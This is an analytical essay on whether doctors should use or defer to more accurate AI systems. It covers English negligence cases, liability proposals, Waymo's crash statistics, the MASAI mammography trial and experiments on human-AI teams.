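| Treat a control group without AI | The group would get worse care, and nobody knows how large it should be or how long the test should last |
| Split patients' data between separate AI systems | Each system would learn from less data and probably be less accurate |
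| Use several different AI systems with the same data | One company may dominate the market or refuse to share its data |
| Tax AI to protect doctors' jobs | Patients would pay more, and some would lose a better diagnosis |
| Excuse doctors who don't use AI | Patients would get worse care, and hospitals could still save money by replacing doctors |
| Excuse doctors who overrule AI, unless they are grossly negligent | Doctors might overrule it too often |

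Froomkin and colleagues see some appeal in the idea that doctors might one day combine several AI systems, as weather forecasters already combine several models to predict hurricanes. They also see some appeal in taxing AI to pay for a small corps of expert radiologists who would monitor the systems and create new training data, but they worry that nobody would know how large the corps should be.

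Froomkin and colleagues call their own proposal the "least-worst solution" and concede that it would be expensive. Hospitals would have to pay for both the AI and the doctor, and some patients might no longer be able to afford care. They also cannot promise that the proposal would produce enough independent data. An override provides useful training data only if the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and such cases become rarer as the AI improves.

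### Whether today's patient should bear the cost

Suppose doctors review 10,000 AI diagnoses. They correct a fifth of the AI's errors but wrongly overrule 1% of its correct answers.

| AI's accuracy alone | AI's errors corrected | New errors | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 9,505 |
| 99% | 20 | 99 | 9,821 |

Review by doctors slightly improves on the first system, which gets 9,500 diagnoses right by itself. With the second system, review leaves 79 more patients with a wrong diagnosis than the system would alone, and it gives developers only 20 corrections to learn from. Unless doctors learn to overrule a better system less often, the remedy works worst in the situation Froomkin and colleagues designed it for.

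In that case, their objection to a control group would apply to their own proposal, since today's patients would get worse care for the benefit of later ones. They could answer that the law would still judge each override by that patient's interests, so no doctor could overrule the AI just to gather data. No patient would then be deliberately sacrificed, but the 79 patients would still have the wrong diagnosis.

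Doctors sometimes accept extra risk to today's patient for the sake of later ones. Trainee surgeons operate on real people, and doctors limit antibiotics partly because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. These practices seem fair when the extra risk is small, and today's patients have themselves benefited from surgeons who trained on earlier ones. So concern for later patients can justify a slightly worse expected outcome for today's patient, but only if those later patients do benefit and there is no less harmful way to help them.

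Reviewing a sample of cases would do less harm than reviewing every case. If a million patients a year use the 99% system, it makes 10,000 errors. At the rates in the table, human review of every case would add 7,900 more. Reviewing 10,000 cases chosen at random would add 79. If the lessons from those cases removed 1% of the system's errors, they would prevent about 100 errors a year.

Hospitals could do better still by separating the doctor's opinion from the power to decide. The doctor would read the scan before seeing the AI's answer, and a disagreement would send the case to a colleague. That would keep doctors in practice and could expose errors that the AI makes repeatedly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that decisions were more accurate when the person and the AI judged independently than under the usual arrangement, in which the AI recommends a decision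 and the person accepts or rejects it. If hospitals can get independent judgments this way, the danger of monoculture is a strong reason to keep paying doctors to read scans, but a weak reason to let each of them overrule the AI.

This solution works less well for treatment, because recording a doctor's opinion doesn't show what would have happened if the patient had followed it. To find out, some patients have to receive the treatment the doctor prefers instead of the one the AI recommends. If the AI's record suggests that the doctor's choice will probably be worse, doctors should offer it only in a trial, to patients who know this and agree to take part.

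## Duties to use AI that depend on validation and explanation

A doctor can have a duty to use AI that depends on more than the AI's accuracy. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that in English medical negligence law, a doctor must use an AI system, or justify departing from its advice, only if regulators have approved it, a respected medical body has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand enough about it to judge that advice. Her framework covers systems that find patterns in medical data, such as scan readers, but not chatbots or other generative AI.

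### Bolam, Bolitho and Marriott

The patient in *Bolam* (1957) suffered severe injuries from convulsions during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had not given him a relaxant drug or restrained him. Medical practice varied at the time, and the defendants won because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they had done. A radiologist who works without AI could raise the same defence, even if most of her colleagues use AI.

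In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a two-year-old boy suffered catastrophic brain damage after his breathing failed. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the judges accepted that a reasonable doctor might not have put a tube into his airway. But they also held that a medical opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis, so the experts who hold it must have weighed the risks against the benefits.

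A doctor lost under this test in *Ian Leslie Marriott and Another v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1998). Marriott fell downstairs in October 1984 and was knocked unconscious. A hospital sent him home the next day. About a week later he still had headaches and no appetite, so his general practitioner, Dr Patel, examined him at home, found nothing abnormal and recommended painkillers. Four days later, Marriott collapsed from bleeding inside his skull, which left him severely disabled. An expert testified that a responsible body of doctors would also have left him at home, but the trial judge found Patel negligent and the Court of Appeal agreed. According to CMS's *Expert witness*, Patel's examination could not rule out a blood clot, while the hospital had equipment that would have found one.

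The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the technology law taskforce mentioned earlier, applied similar reasoning to AI in July 2026. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is good at finding tumours. She might face criticism, especially if her decision could not withstand logical analysis. The law firm Stevens & Bolton points out that the taskforce's statement is not legally binding.

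*Marriott* better supports a duty to investigate further than a duty to believe the AI. A hospital scan in that case would have shown whether the patient had a clot, whereas an AI system often adds another uncertain opinion.

### Why a better average doesn't settle one case

Berz objects that an AI's average record is too little evidence about the individual patient in court. She argues that to prove negligence, the patient would have to show that the AI's superiority was decisive for this patient and this doctor, which is rarely possible.

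An English court faced a similar problem with drugs in *XYZ v Schering* (2002). The claimants relied on statistics linking contraceptive pills to cardiovascular injuries, and the court considered whether doubling the risk was enough to show that a pill had probably caused an injury. Suppose a pill raises the number of blood clots from 10 to 25 per 100,000 women. The pill then caused 15 of the 25 clots, so it probably caused any particular one. If the number rises only to 15, the pill caused 5 of the 15, and no woman could show from the statistics alone that it probably caused hers.

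The same arithmetic could apply to unused AI. If a system would have caught 40 of every 100 tumours that a hospital's radiologists missed, there is only a 40% chance that it would have helped any one of those patients. All 100 would lose if they relied on statistics alone. If the figure were 60, all 100 could win on this point, including the 40 whom the system would not have helped. Running the system on the patient's own scan, where that is still possible, would avoid this problem.

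But this is a problem about causation, which a court judges after the harm. Whether the doctor was careless depends on what she could reasonably have done beforehand, when average results may have been the best guide she had. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) draws a related distinction between predicting something and blaming someone for it. In an example Huq adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop displays a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner can reasonably bet that the screen was blue at noon, and if it wasn't, she was unlucky. If a friend looked at the screen and reported the wrong colour, there may be something wrong with her eyesight. Huq sees no obvious objection to using population statistics for prediction, but thinks they are weaker grounds for blame.

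Berz's objection is therefore stronger when a patient tries to prove what caused her injury than when a doctor decides whether to use AI. A radiologist has a good reason to trust herself over the system if she has measured her own results and found them better, but if she has never measured them, she can't defend herself just by saying that she might be better than average.

### What a doctor needs to know, and when

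Berz's conditions fall into two stages, before a hospital adopts a system and after the system gives an answer about a patient.

| | Using the system | Acting on its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor should not | It lacks approval, or the patient falls outside its intended scope | It conflicts with other evidence and she has not investigated |
| The doctor may | It is approved and suitable, and the patient has given any consent required | It is consistent with the other evidence |
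| The doctor must, or explain why not | A body such as NICE also recommends it, and she knows its scope and limits | She can also understand why it gave this answer |

Before adoption, doctors need to know what an AI system is for, what data its developers used and where it performs badly. Approval mainly concerns safety and technical compliance. Endorsement by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service, also requires evidence that the system is clinically effective and worth its cost. NICE's endorsement spares doctors from assessing the statistics themselves.

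Once those conditions hold, a doctor who does not use the system needs a reason, such as that it was unavailable, it was not designed for patients like this one, or the patient refused. Berz would not accept mere unease or an anecdote about a past mistake. Patients also have a right to know about serious risks, so a doctor may have to tell patients if the system is known to work less well for people like them. The law firm Kennedys suggests that doctors might one day also have to tell patients about AI that the doctors could use but haven't.

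A score such as "malignancy risk: 0.72" is not enough to explain an individual answer. Berz suggests showing which facts about the patient produced the estimate, how uncertain it is, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data. The doctor can then check whether the answer fits everything else she knows. If the doctor and the AI still disagree, the hospital could ask a second doctor, or explain both views to the patient, who could help decide.

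None of this creates a duty to defer, because the doctor can always overrule the AI if she has a good reason. But the reason has to concern something particular about the patient or a recognized limitation of the system. This is close to the policy of overruling only on a decisive fact, from the earlier example of a doctor and a diagnostic rule. An experienced radiologist who feels that a scan looks harmless but can't say why would have trouble defending herself, even if such feelings are often right.

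### A missed brain tumour

Berz describes a doctor who stops investigating because an AI designed to detect early brain tumours has flagged nothing. The patient has a tumour, and the delay causes irreversible harm. To fill in the example, suppose the patient is a 50-year-old man with headaches, NICE recommends the system for adults, and the hospital has the system's test results.

The doctor may use the system because it is approved and she has told the patient about it. Given NICE's recommendation, she would need a reason not to. The system reports a low risk, shows which parts of the scan produced that estimate, and indicates that he resembles the patients in its training data. If he has no other symptoms and his headaches are easing, she can probably rely on the result. His claim against her would then fail, even though the AI was wrong.

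Suppose he also has growing weakness in his left hand. The doctor knows this, but the system analysed only the scan. Sending him home without further tests could be negligent, and NICE's recommendation would be a poor defence. If the system had instead flagged a tumour and she had dismissed the finding, she would have to justify that decision too. She might point to a scar from earlier surgery, if the system was known to mistake such scars for tumours.

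Even if the clinician was careless, the patient must prove that further tests would probably have found the tumour in time. If she was not careless, he might sue the hospital for choosing the system badly or failing to train her. He might also sue the developer, but Clyde & Co explain that British product liability law may not cover software sold on its own.

His claim could become harder if the hospital has not kept the AI's answer. In *Keefe* (2010), a shipping company had broken a legal duty to measure the noise on its boats. The Court of Appeal held that judges in such cases should view the claimant's evidence "benevolently" and the defendant's "critically". In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), by contrast, the judge drew no such inference from a missing call log that nobody had a duty to keep. Berz argues that if a hospital fails to record what an AI recommended, or how the doctor responded, courts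 should likewise be able to count the gap against it.

A more recent case shows how limited this help can be. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 260* (2025) reproduces a judgment about a woman who worked in a garage's office and died of a cancer linked to asbestos. Her husband argued that, because the garage had no air monitoring records, the judge should have accepted his expert's estimate of her exposure. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, partly because the garage would probably have had to keep any such records for only five years. Missing records could not replace the facts the judge had found from other evidence.

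That reasoning could cause trouble for patients. Berz notes that the European Union's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months, but a missed tumour may take years to cause symptoms. Unless hospitals had a duty to keep the AI's answer with the patient's medical records for longer, they could lawfully delete it before the patient knew he was ill.

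### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq also thinks the case for machine decisions depends on the quality of the machine, but he would test the whole system instead of asking someone to review each decision. He writes about governments' use of algorithms to decide matters such as welfare and bail. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision.

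In statistics, a forecast is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 in every 100 people given a 10% risk of a condition turn out to have it. Huq uses the term more broadly, to require that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet common industry standards of performance. He would also want it to comply with due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later. He excludes decisions that involve ethical judgment, which he thinks machines cannot make.

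One of Huq's examples is Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using an AI tool that was effective at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found far fewer defective pipes. A right to a human decision would have supported that choice, but the right Huq proposes might have given residents grounds to challenge it.

His proposal is less convincing in the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that an error does not by itself show that anyone was wronged, since even criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions. He cares about whether the system was flawed, and he expects human review of individual cases to add more errors than it removes.

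That is a good argument against letting officials substitute their own hunches for a prediction, but it doesn't apply to correcting a false record. If a check matches an applicant to a criminal with the same name, better statistics won't help her, and she is likely to notice the mistake first. The right Huq proposes would be stronger if it included a right to correct the facts the machine uses. Those corrections would also help auditors find faults that affect other people.

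### Whether demanding explanations costs lives

Huq thinks the reasons for a machine's decision can lie in its design, such as the choice of its goals and training data, while Berz wants the doctor to understand each recommendation. Her requirement could lead to deaths if the most accurate systems are also the hardest to explain. She allows opaque systems, and a doctor may act on an unexplained warning that ordinary tests confirm. But a patient whose doctor ignores a correct warning may have a weaker claim because nobody could explain the warning.

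In a hypothetical example, an opaque system makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases and an explainable one makes 40. If doctors cannot improve on the opaque system, the explainable one is better only if its explanations help them remove more than 10 errors, net of any new ones they introduce. If the opaque system improves to 10 errors, doctors using the explainable one would have to remove more than 30.

Current explanations may not be very useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of a scan that most influenced the AI, but a radiologist who sees a bright patch over a shadow may still not know why the AI considers the shadow cancer. Berz acknowledges that such tools can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them.

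She also observes that doctors can prescribe a drug without knowing the details of its trials, because they know it met clear standards of safety and effectiveness. She argues that AI approval does not yet offer the same assurance. This suggests that explanations partly make up for weak testing, so the need for them should shrink as testing improves. Berz insists that a doctor must always be able to justify her decision in terms others can understand, but "this system has proved more accurate than doctors for patients like you" seems to meet that requirement.

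Even with better testing, doctors would still need to know whether a patient resembles those in the trials and what information the system lacked. The man with the weak hand needed a doctor who knew that the AI had been given only his scan, which she could know without understanding how it analysed the image.

Requiring endorsement creates a different problem, which is delay. If NICE takes two years to assess a system that would catch 50 more treatable tumours a year, 100 patients' tumours go uncaught, and under Berz's conditions none of those patients could successfully sue a doctor for not using the system. *Marriott* suggests that a court might not wait for endorsement, since the judges considered the danger to the patient and what the hospital could have done about it. But NICE can also consider the false alarms and the other treatments the money could have bought, which a court can easily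 overlook, as in *Helling*.

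## How good the evidence is that the machine is better

The moral and legal arguments for a duty to use AI or defer to it all depend on a particular system outperforming particular people at a particular task. Driverless taxis have the most evidence from ordinary use. Medical AI has impressive results on written cases but fewer from trials with real patients, and the largest of those trials tested an AI working alongside doctors.

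### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

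The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which means its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. For 3 observed crashes, a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true averages that fit the data) runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% fewer than 58.

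Estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had is harder. Waymo has to report many minor bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often don't tell the police even when someone is hurt. Waymo starts with police records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. For crashes causing any injury, it assumes that 32% are never reported to the police, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to the 95% figure.

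The comparison still has gaps. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, and none of its main cities gets much snow. Its cars are also newer than most, but that seems to explain little of the difference. Waymo cites an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years.

The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's record therefore shows that its cars are safer than the average human driver, but not how they compare with a sober, attentive one. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate the crash rate for those miles directly.

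### Outside checks

Waymo produced the latest totals itself, but used peer-reviewed methods. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied those methods to 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found the biggest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's latest figures follow the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of that type where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end collisions, the figures are 88 and 169.

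The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%.

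Teoh and his co-authors also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although they did not correct for unreported injuries. The agreement makes it less likely that Waymo's result depends on its choice of benchmark.

The study is still a preprint and has weaknesses. It relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on the researchers' reading of short, sometimes censored crash descriptions. Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

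None of this evidence covers other companies, because most don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. A good safety record for Waymo is no reason to trust another company's car.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* points out that San Francisco recorded 2,907 traffic injuries in 2025, compared with 2,896 in 2023, even though Waymo was operating there. But city totals are a poor test of whether Waymo's cars are safer per mile, because they depend on how everyone else drives. Waymo can lower them only if its rides replace trips people would otherwise have driven.

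### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries because they are so rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles.

If a driverless fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, its chance of driving *m* hundred million miles without a death would be e^(−1.09*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 2.75. So 275 million miles without a death would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a fleet is safer than human drivers.

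Real fleets will have deaths, which makes the task take longer. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, researchers need about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the count. At the human rate, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before it had that many deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 400 years to cover that distance.

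Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to City Journal. That is 0.91 per 100 million miles, but with only two crashes, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.11 to 3.3.

Whether 0.91 is good depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 220 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All US driving (deaths) | 1.1 to 1.4 | 2.4 to 3.1 |
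| Human drivers in Waymo's areas, without freeways (vehicles in fatal crashes) | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| New York's for-hire drivers (fatal crashes) | 0.86 | 1.9 |

The national rate comes from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). It is a poor match for Waymo's count because it includes freeways and counts people killed. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two cars in a fatal crash. The second row avoids this problem by using the 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted in about 222 billion miles, though their data end in 2024.

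If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the human drivers in the second row, they would still have had about a 14% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. The evidence favours Waymo but is not conclusive, and the company acknowledges that its cars haven't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

Nobody riding in a Waymo died in either crash. In one, which the transport writer Andrew Miller describes in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (2026), a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light, including an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist. The human figures also include drivers who were not at fault, so leaving these crashes out of Waymo's figures would bias the comparison.

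Having 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers does not necessarily mean that Waymo's cars have far fewer fatal ones. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal, while for human drivers in its areas the share is nearer one in ten. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but the higher share could reflect a fleet that avoids most serious crashes but can't escape a speeding car while waiting at a red light.

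### The comparison with New York's taxi and Uber drivers

In July 2026, a research programme at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans argued that Waymo had compared its cars with the wrong drivers, because robotaxis in New York would mostly replace professional ones. They instead compared Waymo's national record with that of the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reports that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile but 1.5 times the rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

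Comparing Waymo with for-hire drivers is sensible, since replacing careful professionals would save fewer people than replacing average drivers. But the 1.5 comes from 3 Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion miles. If the two fleets were equally dangerous, Waymo would have three or more of the 19 crashes about 36% of the time. Open Plans concedes that the limited data make it hard to say which is safer, but still describes Waymo's rate as "significantly higher" in its summary.

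City Journal raises a more serious problem with definitions. The for-hire figures seem to count only injuries that threaten life or cause lasting disability, which would explain why 15 of the 16 crashes the city recorded as causing death or serious injury were fatal. Among all vehicles in New York, about one in 13 such crashes was fatal. At that ratio, for-hire drivers would have had about 190 such crashes rather than 16, and Waymo's rate would be roughly an eighth of theirs.

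That correction is a guess, because nobody knows the true ratio for professional drivers. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* reports that the researchers acknowledged "data discrepancies" in the city's figures for serious for-hire crashes. The result for injuries of all kinds is more reliable because it is based on many more crashes. The table above shows almost the same rate of deaths for Waymo and New York's professional drivers, but they drive in different cities, and New York's streets are slower than most.

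### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied the safety of self-driving vehicles for many years. He told The New Republic that nobody has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet, and that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles first.

A billion miles is a reasonable target. If Waymo's rate of fatal crashes stayed the same, it would have about nine by then, and the interval would run from 0.4 to 1.7 per 100 million miles. The whole interval would be clearly below the 2.2 for human drivers in its areas, but it would include the 0.86 for New York's professional drivers. A result just below the human rate might come sooner, since five fatal crashes in 550 million miles would put the top of the interval at 2.1. Waymo (2026) reports more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace its cars would reach 550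 million in late 2027.

Koopman also objects to relying on totals at all, and expects people to compare robotaxis with humans one incident at a time, because the public will not excuse a car that endangers schoolchildren even if it has saved others elsewhere. This is partly a prediction about the public, and it doesn't show that such a car is more dangerous overall. But individual incidents can reveal a fault before it has caused enough crashes to appear in the averages.

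### California's freeway order

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Earlier that month, three Waymos had driven into a closed construction area on US Route 101, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

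Waymo had already suspended freeway rides after similar incidents in May. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company changed its software and brought the rides back gradually from late July. After the November order, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. On 19 November it filed two safety recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the next day that the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

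The order doesn't contradict Waymo's 95% figure, which covers only surface streets. But even a figure that included freeways could hide a fault of this kind. In an invented example, human drivers and a driverless fleet each cover 100 million miles:

| | Miles | Human crashes | Driverless crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99.9 million | 200 | 20 |
| Construction zones | 0.1 million | 2 | 20 |
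| Total | 100 million | 202 | 40 |

The driverless fleet has 80% fewer crashes overall but ten times as many in construction zones. A regulator could eliminate half of the fleet's crashes by barring it from those zones, which account for a thousandth of its mileage. It would be a mistake to cite the overall figure as a reason to let the cars drive everywhere, or the construction-zone figure as a reason to ban them from every street.

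The lack of collisions on the freeways is weak evidence that the incidents were harmless. If driverless cars had entered 100 closed work zones without hitting anyone, the risk of hitting someone could still be as high as 3% per entry. The journalist Andrew Hawkins, interviewed in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), thinks a human driver would have handled most of these situations easily. He says Waymo's remote staff can help when a car can't handle a situation, but any delay matters more at 70 miles an hour, when the car covers about 100 feet every second.

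The incident on Route 101 also shows how machine errors can repeat. Waymos share the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, others can too. A good update can fix the whole fleet at once, but Waymo's updates haven't always worked. Federal investigators are asking whether a late-2025 update failed to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses, since most of the violations they are examining came after it.

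The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies to such examples by asking how often machines make mistakes that people wouldn't, compared with the reverse. Injury figures include both kinds of mistake, and on surface streets they favour Waymo. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to make the same comparison on freeways.

### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

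The strongest evidence in medicine comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system first scored the examinations for risk. One radiologist then read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with the AI's marks available to help them. *The Lancet* published the final results in 2026:

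| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The trial was designed to test whether using AI would lead to many more interval cancers, and it showed that it did not. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

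The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared over the next two years. Some of the other extra cancers might have surfaced later, so finding them early could help, but some might never have caused harm, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. Only longer follow-up can show how many cancers were in each group.

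In the MASAI trial, screening with AI support found at least as much cancer as standard screening with far less work, which gives a screening programme good reason to adopt the system. The trial is much weaker evidence that a radiologist should defer to the AI, because a radiologist read every examination and the trial never tested the AI alone.

The results of PRAIM, a larger German study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, also favoured AI. Among about 461,000 women in the national screening programme, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, without recalling more women for further tests. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups weren't randomly assigned and the researchers had to adjust for differences between them.

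### Diagnosis outside the scanning room

There is less evidence about AI for general diagnosis. Penda Health and OpenAI ran one of the largest studies in ordinary care in 2025, at 15 Penda clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that reviewed their notes during each visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and judged that clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

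However, patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so even a real reduction in errors might not show up in such calls. Like MASAI, the study tested clinicians using AI, not AI alone.

Much larger claims come from tests on written cases. In June 2025, Microsoft researchers tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, and another AI model supplied the answers and results. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis about 80% of the time. A group of 21 British and American doctors averaged 20% on a subset of the cases, and their tests cost more.

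The doctors worked without colleagues, reference books or internet searches, all of which they would normally use. They were also generalists, who would refer many such patients to a specialist. More importantly, every case in the test had an unusual diagnosis. A family doctor mostly sees people with common complaints, and a system that is very good at diagnosing rare diseases might send many of those patients for tests they don't need. The Microsoft test couldn't measure that because it included no healthy patients.

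An AI can also lose its advantage when people use it. In a randomized study from Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, researchers gave nearly 1,300 members of the British public written medical scenarios. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of the scenarios. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Many of the people using the models left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions.

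Hospital software has shown similar gaps. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. This was much worse than the performance its developer had reported. The result is a good reason to test a system in the hospital that will use it, although the program is far older than today's language models and its failure doesn't predict theirs.

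### Where superiority is established

The evidence supports different conclusions for different tasks:

| Task | Compared with | Is the AI better? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding injury crashes on surface streets in Waymo's main cities | All human drivers there | Established for Waymo |
| Avoiding fatal crashes on the same streets | All human drivers there | Likely |
| Avoiding injury crashes on such streets | Professional drivers | Likely |
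| Driving on freeways or in snow | All human drivers | Unknown, and possibly worse in construction zones |
| Screening mammograms with AI and radiologists | Two radiologists | Established for finding more cancers; unknown for saving lives |
| Reading mammograms without a radiologist | One radiologist | Unknown in general; varies by system |
| Diagnosing difficult written cases | Generalists working without references | Likely |
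| Diagnosing patients in an ordinary clinic without a doctor | Doctors | Unknown |

Waymo's injury record is the only example here of a machine clearly outperforming people in ordinary use without a human driver or doctor.

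## Whether a human override makes decisions better or worse

Whether a doctor should defer to a more accurate AI system depends on what happens when she overrules it. Researchers can find out by comparing people working alone, the AI working alone, and people who see the AI's answer before deciding. If people do better with the AI than without it, that supports a duty to use it. If they still do worse than the AI alone, their overrides may be making decisions worse, which supports a duty to defer.

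### Experiments up to 2024

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

The combination of people and AI usually did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

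One group of researchers tested the same kind of AI advice on different tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone judged only 55% of the reviews correctly, and with the AI's help they reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

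Results varied greatly between the experiments behind these averages, and many participants were students or online workers rather than professionals. The losses came from tasks with a fixed set of answers. When people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could be due to chance. A lawyer who edits an AI's draft contract may therefore add more than one who overrules its yes-or-no prediction about a trial.

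*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known medical trial of this kind. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group had written an answer scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

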